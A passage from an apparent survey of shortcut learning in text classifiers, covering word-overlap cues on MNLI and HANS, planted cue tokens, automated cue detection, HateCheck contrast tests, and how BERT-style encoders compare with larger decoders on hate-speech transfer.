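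McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the training loss has many low points that are about equally good, and that accidents of training decide which one a copy reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this with the same copies. They took two copies with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, averaged the weights in various proportions, and measured the loss of each mixture on ordinary MNLI pairs. If the two copies lie in the same valley of the loss surface, the mixtures do about as well as the copies themselves. If they lie in different valleys, the loss rises in between. The height of this barrier is

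$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\big[L(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2) - \alpha L(\theta_1) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\big]$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the share of the first copy in the mixture. Juneja and colleagues compared the five copies that did best on HANS's word-overlap pairs with the five that did worst. Copies from the same group had little or no barrier between them, but mixing a good copy with a bad one tended to raise the loss.

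Grouping the copies by a variant of this measure produced two clusters. Copies in the smaller cluster treat a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster take more account of grammar but tend to accept any complete clause that appears in the premise. The two clusters therefore rely on different shortcuts.

Longer training may not move a copy out of its cluster. In a second task, recognizing duplicate questions, copies near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted into the larger one, but copies near the center of the smaller cluster moved further into it. The held-out test partly reflects the difference, since the two clusters' MNLI scores also differ. But all of those scores lie within 1.2 points of each other, and a developer who trains one copy has no other score to compare with.

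### Planting a cue

Word overlap was already in MNLI when researchers started to study it. If researchers instead add a cue themselves, they know exactly how strongly it predicts the label and can reverse it.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up tokens in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They enlarged each training set by 20% with copies of existing texts, inserted a token into each copy, and set the label according to the token, regardless of the text. In harder versions, the label depended on two tokens appearing together, or on their order. On new texts with planted tokens, BERT gave the label the tokens indicated at least 99.7% of the time. The researchers had chosen the tokens at random, so they contradicted the original label in about half of these texts.

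On the original test sets, where the tokens never appear, BERT's accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.6 points on average. A developer who saw only those scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem, because a cue that is missing from the test set can't affect the score, however completely the classifier depends on it.

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted cues that look more like those in real data. For one cue, they inserted the word "honestly" into no one-star Yelp reviews, 25% of two-star reviews, 50% of three-star reviews, 75% of four-star reviews and all five-star reviews. They kept this pattern in one test set and reversed it in another, so that every one-star review contained the word. They did the same with short texts expressing one of four emotions, from neutral to excitement.

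The other cues were less tied to a single word. In one version, any of 15 phrases such as "frankly speaking" replaced "honestly". In another, an opening sentence gave the author's location, which was more often a country in positive reviews and a city in negative ones. For style cues, the language model Llama 2 rewrote the texts to sound formal or casual, or like Shakespeare or Hemingway. The table gives BERT's accuracy, averaged over five runs.

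| Planted cue | Yelp, cue as in training (%) | Yelp, cue reversed (%) | Emotions, cue as in training (%) | Emotions, cue reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 63.4 | 36.4 | 91.4 | 20.3 |
| One of 15 synonyms | 63.5 | 44.8 | 91.0 | 50.2 |
| Country or city | 65.0 | 38.1 | 91.5 | 33.7 |
| Formal or casual | 60.8 | 41.5 | 89.1 | 30.2 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 60.4 | 33.3 | 73.7 | 18.7 |

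BERT's accuracy on the emotion texts fell below the 25% expected from random guessing when "honestly" was reversed. Macro F1, which counts each emotion equally, fell from 83.4% to 35.3%, a smaller drop than in accuracy, so BERT probably got worse mostly on the most common emotions.

The country and city results show that a cue can be a whole category of words. No place name in the test sets had appeared in the planted training sentences, so BERT must have learned the difference between countries and cities in general. Pretraining presumably made that easy. A developer who searched the training data for individual words that predict the label could miss such a cue, because each name is rare.

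Zhou and colleagues also planted subject-matter cues in beer reviews, where the task was to predict the palate rating. In one experiment, they attached a passage about the beer's aroma to most of the favorable reviews and a passage about its appearance to most of the unfavorable ones. Reversing this pairing lowered BERT's score by 12 points. In another, every review came with an aroma passage whose rating matched the palate rating, and breaking this link lowered the score by 22 points. Reviewers who like one aspect of a beer often like the others, so the second kind of cue is likely to occur naturally.

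When Zhou and colleagues made a cue less likely to be inserted during training, the gap between the two test sets usually shrank. A complete reversal is also a worst case, since most cues in daily use only become less reliable. Llama 2 may have changed the meaning of some texts when it rewrote them, and the researchers checked the rewrites only with samples and ratings from GPT-4o. But both test sets contain rewritten texts, so such mistakes should lower both scores and explain little of the difference between them.

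### From a correlation to a shortcut

Planted cues show what BERT can learn, but not which cues it has learned from unaltered data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) describes an automated way to identify those cues. It uses language models to propose cues and edit them out, and statistical tests to decide which ones the model has learned.

For MNLI, GPT-4o first read 5,000 pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposed surface patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. One line checks whether the hypothesis contains "never", "no", "not" or a similar word. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172 of the 625 proposals.

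The next step is to test whether each pattern predicts a label. Among pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, 53% are contradictions, compared with about 28% of other pairs. The odds of a contradiction are therefore 2.86 times as high when the cue is present, a figure called the odds ratio. A cue passes if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and the association is statistically significant in two separate parts of the data, after correcting for the large number of cues tested. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten cues with the best combination of odds ratio, precision and coverage (the share of the label's examples that contain the cue).

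A classifier may ignore a cue that predicts the label. As a first check, they looked at pairs that contain the cue but have some other label, to see whether the classifier was unusually likely to choose the cue's label. All ten cues passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. GPT-4o then rewrote pairs so that the cue disappeared and the correct label stayed the same. The line of code confirmed the removal, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the label. The measured effect is the average change in the probability that the classifier gives to the cue's label $y$:

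$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[p(y \mid x_j') - p(y \mid x_j)\big]$$

Here $x_j$ is an original pair and $x_j'$ is its edited version. A cue counts as exploited if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level.

BERT exploited nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa exploited six. Each model exploited the same cues in all three of its training runs. The table shows six of the ten cues.

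| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change in BERT's probability (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half of the words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
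| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

It is still unclear whether BERT uses the cue in the last row. That cue has the highest odds ratio of all ten, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee a shortcut in the classifier. But its measured effect is almost as large as that of negation words, which passed. The main difference is that it was tested on 27 edited pairs instead of 421. By their own calculation, a sample that small had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

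The procedure can also underestimate an effect, as one edited pair about temples in Nepal shows. The original hypothesis is that the temples never take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In GPT-4o's version, they "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The code counts the negation as removed because its list includes "can't" and "not" but omits "cannot". If BERT also treats "cannot" as a sign of contradiction, the edit removed less of the cue than the code's count suggests.

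Mistakes in the other direction may matter more. A graduate student checked 50 of the edited inference pairs and judged that the label had changed in five, for instance because "never" had become "rarely", though all five were borderline. If the label really did change in one pair out of ten, even a perfect classifier would appear to exploit a shortcut. The probability it gives the original label would fall from 100% to zero on those pairs, lowering its average by 10 points, about as much as many of the effects in the table.

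Both classifiers read the same edited pairs, so changed labels should have affected RoBERTa as well as BERT. For three of the contradiction cues, RoBERTa's probability fell by less than 3 points, so changed labels can't account for BERT's larger falls on those cues. This argument doesn't apply to word overlap, because both classifiers' probabilities fell. Removing shared words also means paraphrasing, which can make the inference harder for any reader.

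Ravuru and Srivastava also tested their classifiers on HANS. On the word-overlap pairs where the cue is misleading, BERT averaged 9.5% and RoBERTa 80.5%. So overlap affects RoBERTa's confidence but seldom decides its answer on these pairs. RoBERTa still scored only 30% when the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise, and 41% when it was a complete clause from the premise.

### Sentiment words and toxic comments

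The same procedure found ten cues in each of two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The cues were lists of words such as "superb", "excellent" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the twenty appeared in enough reviews to test, and none of these met the criteria for an exploited shortcut. Removing them changed BERT's predicted probability by less than one percentage point on average.

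Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words express what the label records. An editor who removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative must leave the other criticism in place or reword it, and BERT can still respond to that. IMDB reviews also average about 231 tokens, so one word is a small part of the evidence. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, but not that it reads sentences properly, since it could pass by adding up all the positive and negative words in a review. The experiment covered only one training run.

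CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities, including Christian, Muslim, Black and female. All ten cues passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, and their effects were much larger than in MNLI. Removing racial or ethnic terms lowered the probability of "toxic" by 48 percentage points, and removing words like "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it by about 66.

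Each of these figures is an upper limit on the effect of a single cue, because GPT-4o removed all the cues in a comment together. An edit that took out the name of an ethnic group may also have taken out an insult. When GPT-4o removed one cue at a time, nine of the ten still passed for BERT. Insults are also a questionable example of a shortcut, since they are part of what makes a comment toxic, much as "terrible" is part of what makes a review negative. A comment without its insults can still be toxic but milder, in which case a lower probability is correct. The people who checked these edits judged whether the label still held and whether the cue was gone, but not whether the comment had become milder.

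Measuring accuracy on unedited comments avoids the problems of editing. BERT classified 92.6% of all test comments correctly. Ravuru and Srivastava also divided the comments that mention an identity into 16 groups, one for each combination of identity and label. BERT's accuracy in its worst group was 59.0%. RoBERTa's was 55.7%, although RoBERTa had done better than BERT on HANS.

BERT's worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, and it missed about two in five of them. The cue tests don't readily explain these misses, because religious words made BERT more likely to label a comment toxic. That effect alone would cause false alarms on harmless comments. Finding the cause of the misses would take a separate experiment, since worst-group accuracy only shows where a classifier fails.

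### Changing the label and keeping the words

GPT-4o's edits removed a cue without changing the label, but an experiment can also change the label while keeping most of the words. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that dataset builders do this by hand, making small changes to test-set texts that reverse the correct answer. For example, one negative film review says that "offbeat humour abounds but it all fails miserably" to connect with the audience. In the edited version, offbeat humour still abounds, but the film "creates a deep connection with the audience", which makes the review positive.

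The original text and its edited versions form a contrast set. A classifier is consistent on a set if it gets every text in it right. A classifier that is right on 90% of texts, with independent errors, would be consistent on only 66% of four-text sets, so consistency scores are best compared with each other rather than with ordinary accuracy. Ordinary accuracy also fell, by up to 25% in some cases, when Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. The editors worked without seeing any classifier's answers, so they were not targeting one model's weaknesses. One person could often produce 1,000 texts in about a week.

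*HateCheck* (2020) applies the idea to hate speech with 29 functional tests, each of which checks one ability. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues chose the tests by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organizations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests use hateful texts, and 11 use harmless texts that resemble them. For example, *HateCheck* pairs "I hate immigrants" with "I love immigrants". *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages.

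Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of BERT on about 25,000 tweets and another on about 100,000 tweets from a different collection. The table shows both models' accuracy on five of the tests.

| Test | Example | Correct label | BERT, smaller collection (%) | BERT, larger collection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion | I hate immigrants. | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 |
| Positive statement | I love immigrants. | Harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 |
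| Negated hate | No Muslim deserves to die. | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Criticism that quotes hate | Calling immigrants "scum" is deeply hurtful. | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 |
| Swearing without hate | A curse about a bad day | Harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The classifiers flagged many texts simply for naming a group but had no trouble with swearing. The tweets they trained on probably explain the difference. The smaller collection labels offensive tweets separately from hateful ones, and the larger one has a separate label for abusive tweets. Röttger and colleagues counted offensive and abusive tweets as not hateful, so BERT saw plenty of swearing in texts that weren't labeled hateful.

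HateCheck also replaces one group's name with another's and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so only the name can explain a difference in accuracy between groups. On these sentences, the BERT trained on the smaller collection was right 35% of the time when the group was women and 69% to 74% of the time for each of the other six groups.

Both classifiers had held-out macro F1 scores of only about 70%, so excellent scores weren't hiding the failure. Training also gave extra weight to the rare hateful tweets, which encourages false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced them but missed more hate. A commercial filter that Röttger and colleagues tested in January 2021 had the opposite problem. It scored 100% on positive statements about groups but let through 92% of texts like "I hate immigrants", so a score on harmless texts is hard to interpret without the score on their hateful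 counterparts.

### Are built examples too unnatural?

A common objection is that nobody writes sentences like these. "The judge by the actor stopped the banker", from HANS, is grammatical but odd, and its oddness might be why a classifier gets it wrong. HateCheck's texts are more ordinary. Five people reviewed each of its 3,901 original texts, and at most one of the five found any given text unrealistic. But the texts average only nine words, and a single realistic sentence can still be unlike a typical forum post.

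Some designs deal with this objection better than others. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, both test sets contain the same sorts of odd insertions and differ only in how the insertions relate to the labels, so oddness alone can't explain why one score is so much lower. In their two-token experiments, Bastings and colleagues also put single tokens into ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so that BERT couldn't treat any text with a strange token as a special case.

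The failures also occur in text that nobody wrote to cause them. In one held-out MNLI pair, a character leaves Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from an uncle. The hypothesis reuses most of those words but says that the character borrowed Whitebelly. All 100 copies of BERT misclassified this pair. The low accuracy on some groups in CivilComments was also measured on real comments.

Edits raise a different problem, because changing one property of a text usually changes others. Removing a word can make a sentence shorter, vaguer or milder, and rewriting it in Shakespeare's style changes nearly everything else and may change the meaning too. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method measures the effect of the whole edit. Swapping one group's name for another changes less, but the two names still differ in how often they appear in the training data and in which words appear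 around them.

As Gardner and colleagues note, a contrast set can show that a classifier has gone wrong but can't confirm that it works, because nobody can write every possible variation of a text. A classifier that correctly leaves "I love immigrants" unflagged may still flag a longer post that expresses the same view less directly.

These tests do not measure how often a classifier will be wrong in use, which also depends on how common the difficult texts are.

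## Small encoders compared with larger language models

Larger language models usually do better than small encoders on unfamiliar texts, but some fail as badly as BERT, and most of the comparisons change several things besides size. Small encoders also use context. The common explanation for BERT's failures on HANS and HateCheck, that small classifiers react to words while larger models take in the context, is therefore too strong.

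### Attention in encoders and decoders

Large language models such as GPT, Llama and Qwen are decoders, transformers that write text by predicting one token after another. Their attention layers work like those of BERT, an encoder, except that each token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones, rather than on the whole text. This is because a decoder has to predict each token from the tokens before it.

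The sentence "Calling refugees 'vermin' is cruel" quotes a slur to condemn it. In BERT, the vector for "vermin" can include information from both "calling" and "cruel" from the first layer on. In a decoder, it can include information from "calling" but not from "cruel", which comes later. The decoder can combine information from all three words only in later tokens' vectors, such as that of the last token, where developers usually attach the classification head. The small encoder therefore has, if anything, freer access to the context than the large decoder.

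A classifier that adds up fixed word weights would count "vermin" as much in "Calling refugees vermin is cruel" as in "Refugees are vermin". Giving "cruel" a negative weight would lower the first sentence's hate score, but it would also lower the score of "These cruel vermin should leave." A transformer can make the effect of "vermin" depend on whether "calling" comes before it, and training determines how strongly. BERT correctly classified only 27% to 33% of HateCheck's sentences that condemn hate speech, so any use it made of context was usually too weak to outweigh the slur.

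The labels can also teach a model to ignore context. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Measuring Hate Speech, a large collection of online comments. One comment, a song lyric with slurs and a violent wish, is labelled "hateful". Girón and colleagues consider the label a mistake because the poster was quoting the lyric. A 24-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the collection also classified it as hateful.

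### Encoders against models that only count words

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared encoders with older designs when encoders were new. One older design was a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Others fed ready-made word vectors into an LSTM, which processes words in sequence, or a convolutional network, which combines neighboring words. The researchers trained each model on the short expert phrases of SST-2 and tested it on IMDB's full-length amateur reviews, then did the reverse. The table shows accuracy, and its LSTM and convolutional network results use word2vec vectors.

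| Model | Trained on SST-2: SST-2 (%) | Trained on SST-2: IMDB (%) | Trained on IMDB: IMDB (%) | Trained on IMDB: SST-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| LSTM | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| Convolutional network | 85.3 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| BERT-base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| BERT-large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |

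On the unfamiliar reviews, BERT-base beat the model that only counts words by 9 to 14 points. Knowing which words have similar meanings doesn't account for this, because a simple average of word2vec vectors also contains that information and scored only 76.4% and 68.5% on them. The ability to use word order doesn't guarantee good transfer either. The LSTM has that ability, but after training on IMDB it did much worse on SST-2 than the bag of words. (With another set of word vectors, GloVe, it scored 79.9%.)

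BERT-large was about a point more accurate than BERT-base on unfamiliar reviews, but its accuracy dropped at least as much between familiar and unfamiliar reviews. Larger size seemed to hurt BERT in a test of how well models judge the similarity of two sentences. After training on news headlines, the models were tested on a different set of news sentences, and their correlation with human ratings fell by 25 points for BERT-large and 17 for BERT-base. RoBERTa-large, which is about as big as BERT-large, lost 16 points and still had a much higher correlation than either.

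Hendrycks and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's advantage largely to its larger and more varied pretraining data. They also point out that the amount of text can't be the only factor, since GloVe's training data had about 840 billion tokens and BERT's had about 3 billion.

They also warn that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can make a classifier less robust. Their main example, from reading comprehension, is weak evidence for this. When models trained on questions about CNN articles were tested on questions about Daily Mail articles, DistilBERT's score fell by 10.2 points and BERT-base's by 6.6. But both scores rose in the opposite direction, so the Daily Mail questions must be harder. On the Daily Mail questions alone, training on CNN instead of the Daily Mail lowered the two models' scores by nearly the same amount, 1.9 points for DistilBERT and 1.5 for BERT-base.

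### HANS and model size

Size made a clearer difference on HANS. In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) fine-tuned each of ten encoders on MNLI twice, once with Hugging Face's training program and once with their own. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on the full HANS test. The MNLI scores in the table come from the researchers' own program.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI (%) | HANS, library's program (%) | HANS, own program (%) |
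|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 | 67.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-medium | 42 | 80.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 84.0 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 86.5 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 84.2 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 82.1 |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, MNLI accuracy rose by nearly 13 points while HANS accuracy stayed close to 50%. Only the larger BERT models improved on HANS. RoBERTa-large reached 82%, but if it was right on nearly all the pairs where word overlap gives the correct answer, it got about a third of the others wrong.

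Parameter count is a poor predictor of performance across model designs. ALBERT-base has a quarter of BERT-medium's parameters and did far better. ALBERT reuses one set of weights in every layer, so ALBERT-base does about as much computation as BERT-base. RoBERTa-base matched BERT-large with about a third of the parameters. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, RoBERTa was also much less affected by word overlap than BERT.

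BERT-base scored 54% on HANS with one training program and 69% with the other, although its MNLI scores differed by only 0.3 points. Switching programs changed its HANS score more than a threefold increase in size did under the researchers' own program. Bhargava and colleagues could not fully explain the difference between programs. They found that models needed longer fine-tuning to do better on HANS, though the extra training hardly changed the larger models' MNLI scores. They cite earlier work that traced the need for longer fine-tuning to the few MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap cue, which a model takes longer to learn.

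### Trained on one hate-speech dataset, tested on others

Girón and colleagues made the most direct comparison of encoders with current decoders, as baselines for a checklist method of detecting hate speech. They fine-tuned four encoders and eight decoders with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each with a classification head. The training data came from Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain (posts from Twitter and Gab) or Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They tested each model on the test set from its training dataset, on the other two datasets, and on HateCheck and ETHOS (a small set of online comments).

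To measure what a model $M$ keeps when it moves from dataset $D_1$ to dataset $D_2$, they define relative AUC:

$$\mathrm{RelAUC}(M; D_1, D_2) = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}(M(D_1^{\text{train}});\, D_2^{\text{test}})}{\mathrm{AUC}(M(D_1^{\text{train}});\, D_1^{\text{test}})} \times 100$$

A model with an AUC of 0.90 on its held-out test set and 0.72 on unfamiliar data has a relative AUC of 80%. This ratio understates the loss because random scores give an AUC of 0.5. The part above chance has fallen by almost half, from 0.40 to 0.22.

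In the table, "own" is the AUC on the test set from the same dataset used for training, and "others" is the average AUC on the other four test sets.

| Model | Measuring Hate Speech: own | Others | HateXplain: own | Others | Stormfront: own | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.845 | 0.665 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.872 | 0.738 | 0.873 | 0.709 | 0.890 | 0.751 |
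| DeBERTa-base | 0.763 | 0.778 | 0.149 | 0.288 | 0.615 | 0.500 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.877 | 0.751 | 0.859 | 0.680 | 0.856 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.894 | 0.851 | 0.911 | 0.788 | 0.927 | 0.789 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.909 | 0.864 | 0.920 | 0.830 | 0.940 | 0.827 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.907 | 0.886 | 0.921 | 0.884 | 0.922 | 0.861 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.908 | 0.890 | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.945 | 0.796 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.911 | 0.887 | 0.926 | 0.832 | 0.939 | 0.857 |
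| Gemma 3 12B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.928 | 0.861 | 0.937 | 0.872 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.924 | 0.658 | 0.934 | 0.809 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.913 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.864 | 0.950 | 0.862 |

Excluding DeBERTa, every decoder beat every encoder on held-out data from the training dataset, usually by a modest margin, and the margin was much wider on other datasets. After training on Measuring Hate Speech, Llama 3 1B's AUC was only 0.017 higher than ModernBERT's on that dataset's test set but 0.100 higher on the other datasets. On average, the three encoders kept about 85% of their AUC on other datasets, while the decoders kept 95% to nearly 100%.

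HateCheck, with its negations, quotations and condemnations of hate, produced the largest differences. After training on Measuring Hate Speech, the three encoders had AUCs of 0.663 to 0.714 on it, and the decoders had 0.883 to 0.965. The results are not broken down by type of sentence, so they don't show how much of this came from quoted slurs. (The paper prints BERT's relative AUC on HateCheck as 94%, but 0.663 divided by 0.869 is 76%. Other HateCheck percentages in the same table have similar errors, which make all the models look more robust than they were.)

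Mistral 24B was the exception among the decoders. Trained on HateXplain, it scored 0.924 on the held-out test and 0.658 on other datasets, where it did worse than BERT. Its AUC on HateCheck was 0.524, close to random. Mistral 7B reached 0.862 on the other datasets, but its held-out score was almost the same as Mistral 24B's, so a developer with only the held-out test would have had no reason to prefer it. Girón and colleagues report a single result for each model and dataset, so this may have been one bad training run, but McCoy's hundred copies of BERT show that a bad run can easily go unnoticed.

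DeBERTa's results need a different explanation, because its AUC of 0.149 on HateXplain is far below the 0.5 or so that guessing would give. Reversing its scores would give AUCs of 0.851 on HateXplain and 0.712 elsewhere, about the same as RoBERTa's, so someone may have swapped the two classes. Relative AUC divides by the home score, here 0.149, so DeBERTa had the highest relative AUC of all the models, 194%.

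### Size and pretraining

Size may not fully explain the decoders' advantage, because larger decoders didn't always transfer better than smaller ones. The larger Llama models generally did, but Gemma's 4-billion-parameter version did as well as the 27-billion one after training on Measuring Hate Speech or Stormfront, and better after training on HateXplain. The biggest improvement in the table is usually from the encoders to Llama 3 1B, which has about ten times as many parameters as BERT-base but also a different design and far more pretraining text. More text doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since ModernBERT was also pretrained on far more text than BERT, and the two encoders transferred about equally well.

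In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four embedding models and three ordinary decoders on tweets from extremist groups that express hate without explicit slurs. Embedding models are trained to turn a text into a single useful vector, partly through contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. The researchers then tested the models on DynaHate, which people wrote to fool a classifier, and on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities. The table gives macro F1, averaged over five runs except in the first row, which comes from an earlier study that trained RoBERTa with a method called LAHN.

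| Model | Parameters (billions) | Held-out tweets (%) | DynaHate (%) | ToxiGen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with LAHN | under 0.4 | 80.6 | 49.5 | 64.5 |
| E5 (embedding) | 0.56 | 79.6 | 58.9 | 71.3 |
| Stella (embedding) | 1.5 | 79.7 | 63.2 | 80.2 |
| Jasper (embedding) | 2 | 81.7 | 63.9 | 80.8 |
| NV-Embed (embedding) | 7 | 81.2 | 72.6 | 84.8 |
| Gemma | 7 | 77.8 | 55.2 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 78.4 | 54.2 | 63.4 |
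| Qwen3 | 8 | 77.0 | 56.7 | 71.4 |

Among the embedding models, the larger ones transferred better. E5 and NV-Embed were less than 2 points apart on the held-out tweets and about 14 apart on the other two datasets. But Gemma and Llama 3, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did about as well on ToxiGen as RoBERTa did. NV-Embed is itself a further-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, which suggests that its additional training mattered more than its size. (RoBERTa's DynaHate score is an unfair comparison, because RoBERTa was the classifier that DynaHate's writers were trying to fool.)

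The weak results of the ordinary decoders are hard to reconcile with those of Girón and colleagues, whose decoders of the same size transferred well. The studies differ in their tasks and training settings, and also in their metrics, since F1 depends on a threshold and AUC does not. Cheremetiev and colleagues trained the ordinary decoders at 30 times the learning rate they used for E5, Stella and Jasper, so the decoders' weights may have moved much further from their pretrained values.

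NV-Embed's predictions also depended on which group was named. It gave "Jews are stupid" a 0.69 probability of being hateful and "White people are stupid" 0.53. The researchers found that it tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people. These errors resemble those that the much smaller BERT classifiers made on HateCheck.

### Training all of a model or part of it

Girón and colleagues updated every weight of their encoders but used LoRA, which freezes the original weights, for the larger decoders. (The paper has conflicting descriptions of how they fine-tuned the decoders with 1 to 4 billion parameters.) Perhaps the decoders transferred better because fine-tuning had less chance to overwrite what they had learned in pretraining. Girón and colleagues didn't train any model both ways, but two other studies make it possible to check this explanation.

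Bhargava and colleagues tried adapters, which are small trainable layers added to a model whose other weights stay fixed. They expected adapters to keep the flaws in MNLI from damaging the model's general knowledge of language, but adapters did worse than full fine-tuning on HANS. With the library's training program, BERT-large scored 57% with adapters and 72% with full fine-tuning, and RoBERTa-base scored 57% and 73%. On MNLI, the two methods differed by little more than a point. The adapter results come from single runs, but the HANS differences are several times the usual spread between runs in that study.

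Cheremetiev and colleagues compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the whole language model and trains only the classification head. With linear probing, NV-Embed's F1 was 1.4 points lower than with fine-tuning on the held-out tweets, 7.0 lower on DynaHate and 8.3 lower on ToxiGen. The fine-tuned version used LoRA, so it also trained only a small number of parameters. For E5, however, the frozen model scored 3.5 points higher on DynaHate. The results give little support to the idea that freezing weights protects a classifier from shortcuts. The head can still learn shortcuts from a frozen model's output, and training may need to change the deeper layers before a classifier can use better cues.

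### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

A language model that classifies from an instruction alone hasn't trained on the dataset's labels, so it can't have learned cues peculiar to that dataset unless its pretraining text included the labelled data. Girón and colleagues also tested their decoders this way, asking whether each text was hate speech and using the probability of "yes" as the score. The table compares these results with those of models fine-tuned on Measuring Hate Speech. No model in the table was fine-tuned on any of the four test datasets.

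| Model | ETHOS | HateCheck | HateXplain | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.800 | 0.663 | 0.707 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3 1B, prompted | 0.713 | 0.718 | 0.534 | 0.726 |
| Llama 3 1B, fine-tuned | 0.865 | 0.883 | 0.787 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted | 0.832 | 0.868 | 0.605 | 0.806 |
| Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | 0.891 | 0.906 | 0.844 | 0.914 |

Fine-tuning on a different dataset improved both decoders on every test set, so it taught them something general about which texts annotators call hateful, along with any cues specific to that dataset. The prompted 27-billion-parameter model was only slightly ahead of BERT on ETHOS and Stormfront and well behind it on HateXplain, but far ahead on HateCheck. This fits with large models being better at telling a hateful sentence from a harmless one with similar words, even if BERT can rank ordinary posts about as well.

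In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) combined the two approaches by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter decoder, on about 650,000 examples of instructions with correct answers, which they built from 36 English hate-speech datasets. They tested the resulting model, HIPPO, on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. In some tasks the model answers yes or no, and in others it identifies the type of hate, finds the toxic part of a text or writes a politer version. To see how well the model handled a new dataset, they also trained nine more versions, each without one of the nine datasets.

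Qwen3-4B scored an average of 50.4 without any of this training, 56.4 when trained on all the datasets except the tested one, and 70.3 when trained on all of them. So 6 points of the 20-point gain carried over to datasets that the model had not trained on. This average includes tasks with categories that appear in no other dataset, which a model can hardly learn from the rest. On the five tasks that only require deciding whether a text is hateful, offensive, sexist or misogynous, the averages were 67.4, 73.2 and 78.2, so about half of the gain carried over.

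On one task, leaving the dataset out of training lowered the score from 80.0 to 29.3, below the untrained model's 33.3. Part of that task is to decide whether a tweet has a specific target. The dataset's rules count only individuals as targets, while some of the other datasets also count groups. The label therefore means something different in this dataset, and a model of any size would get it wrong unless someone gave it the rule.

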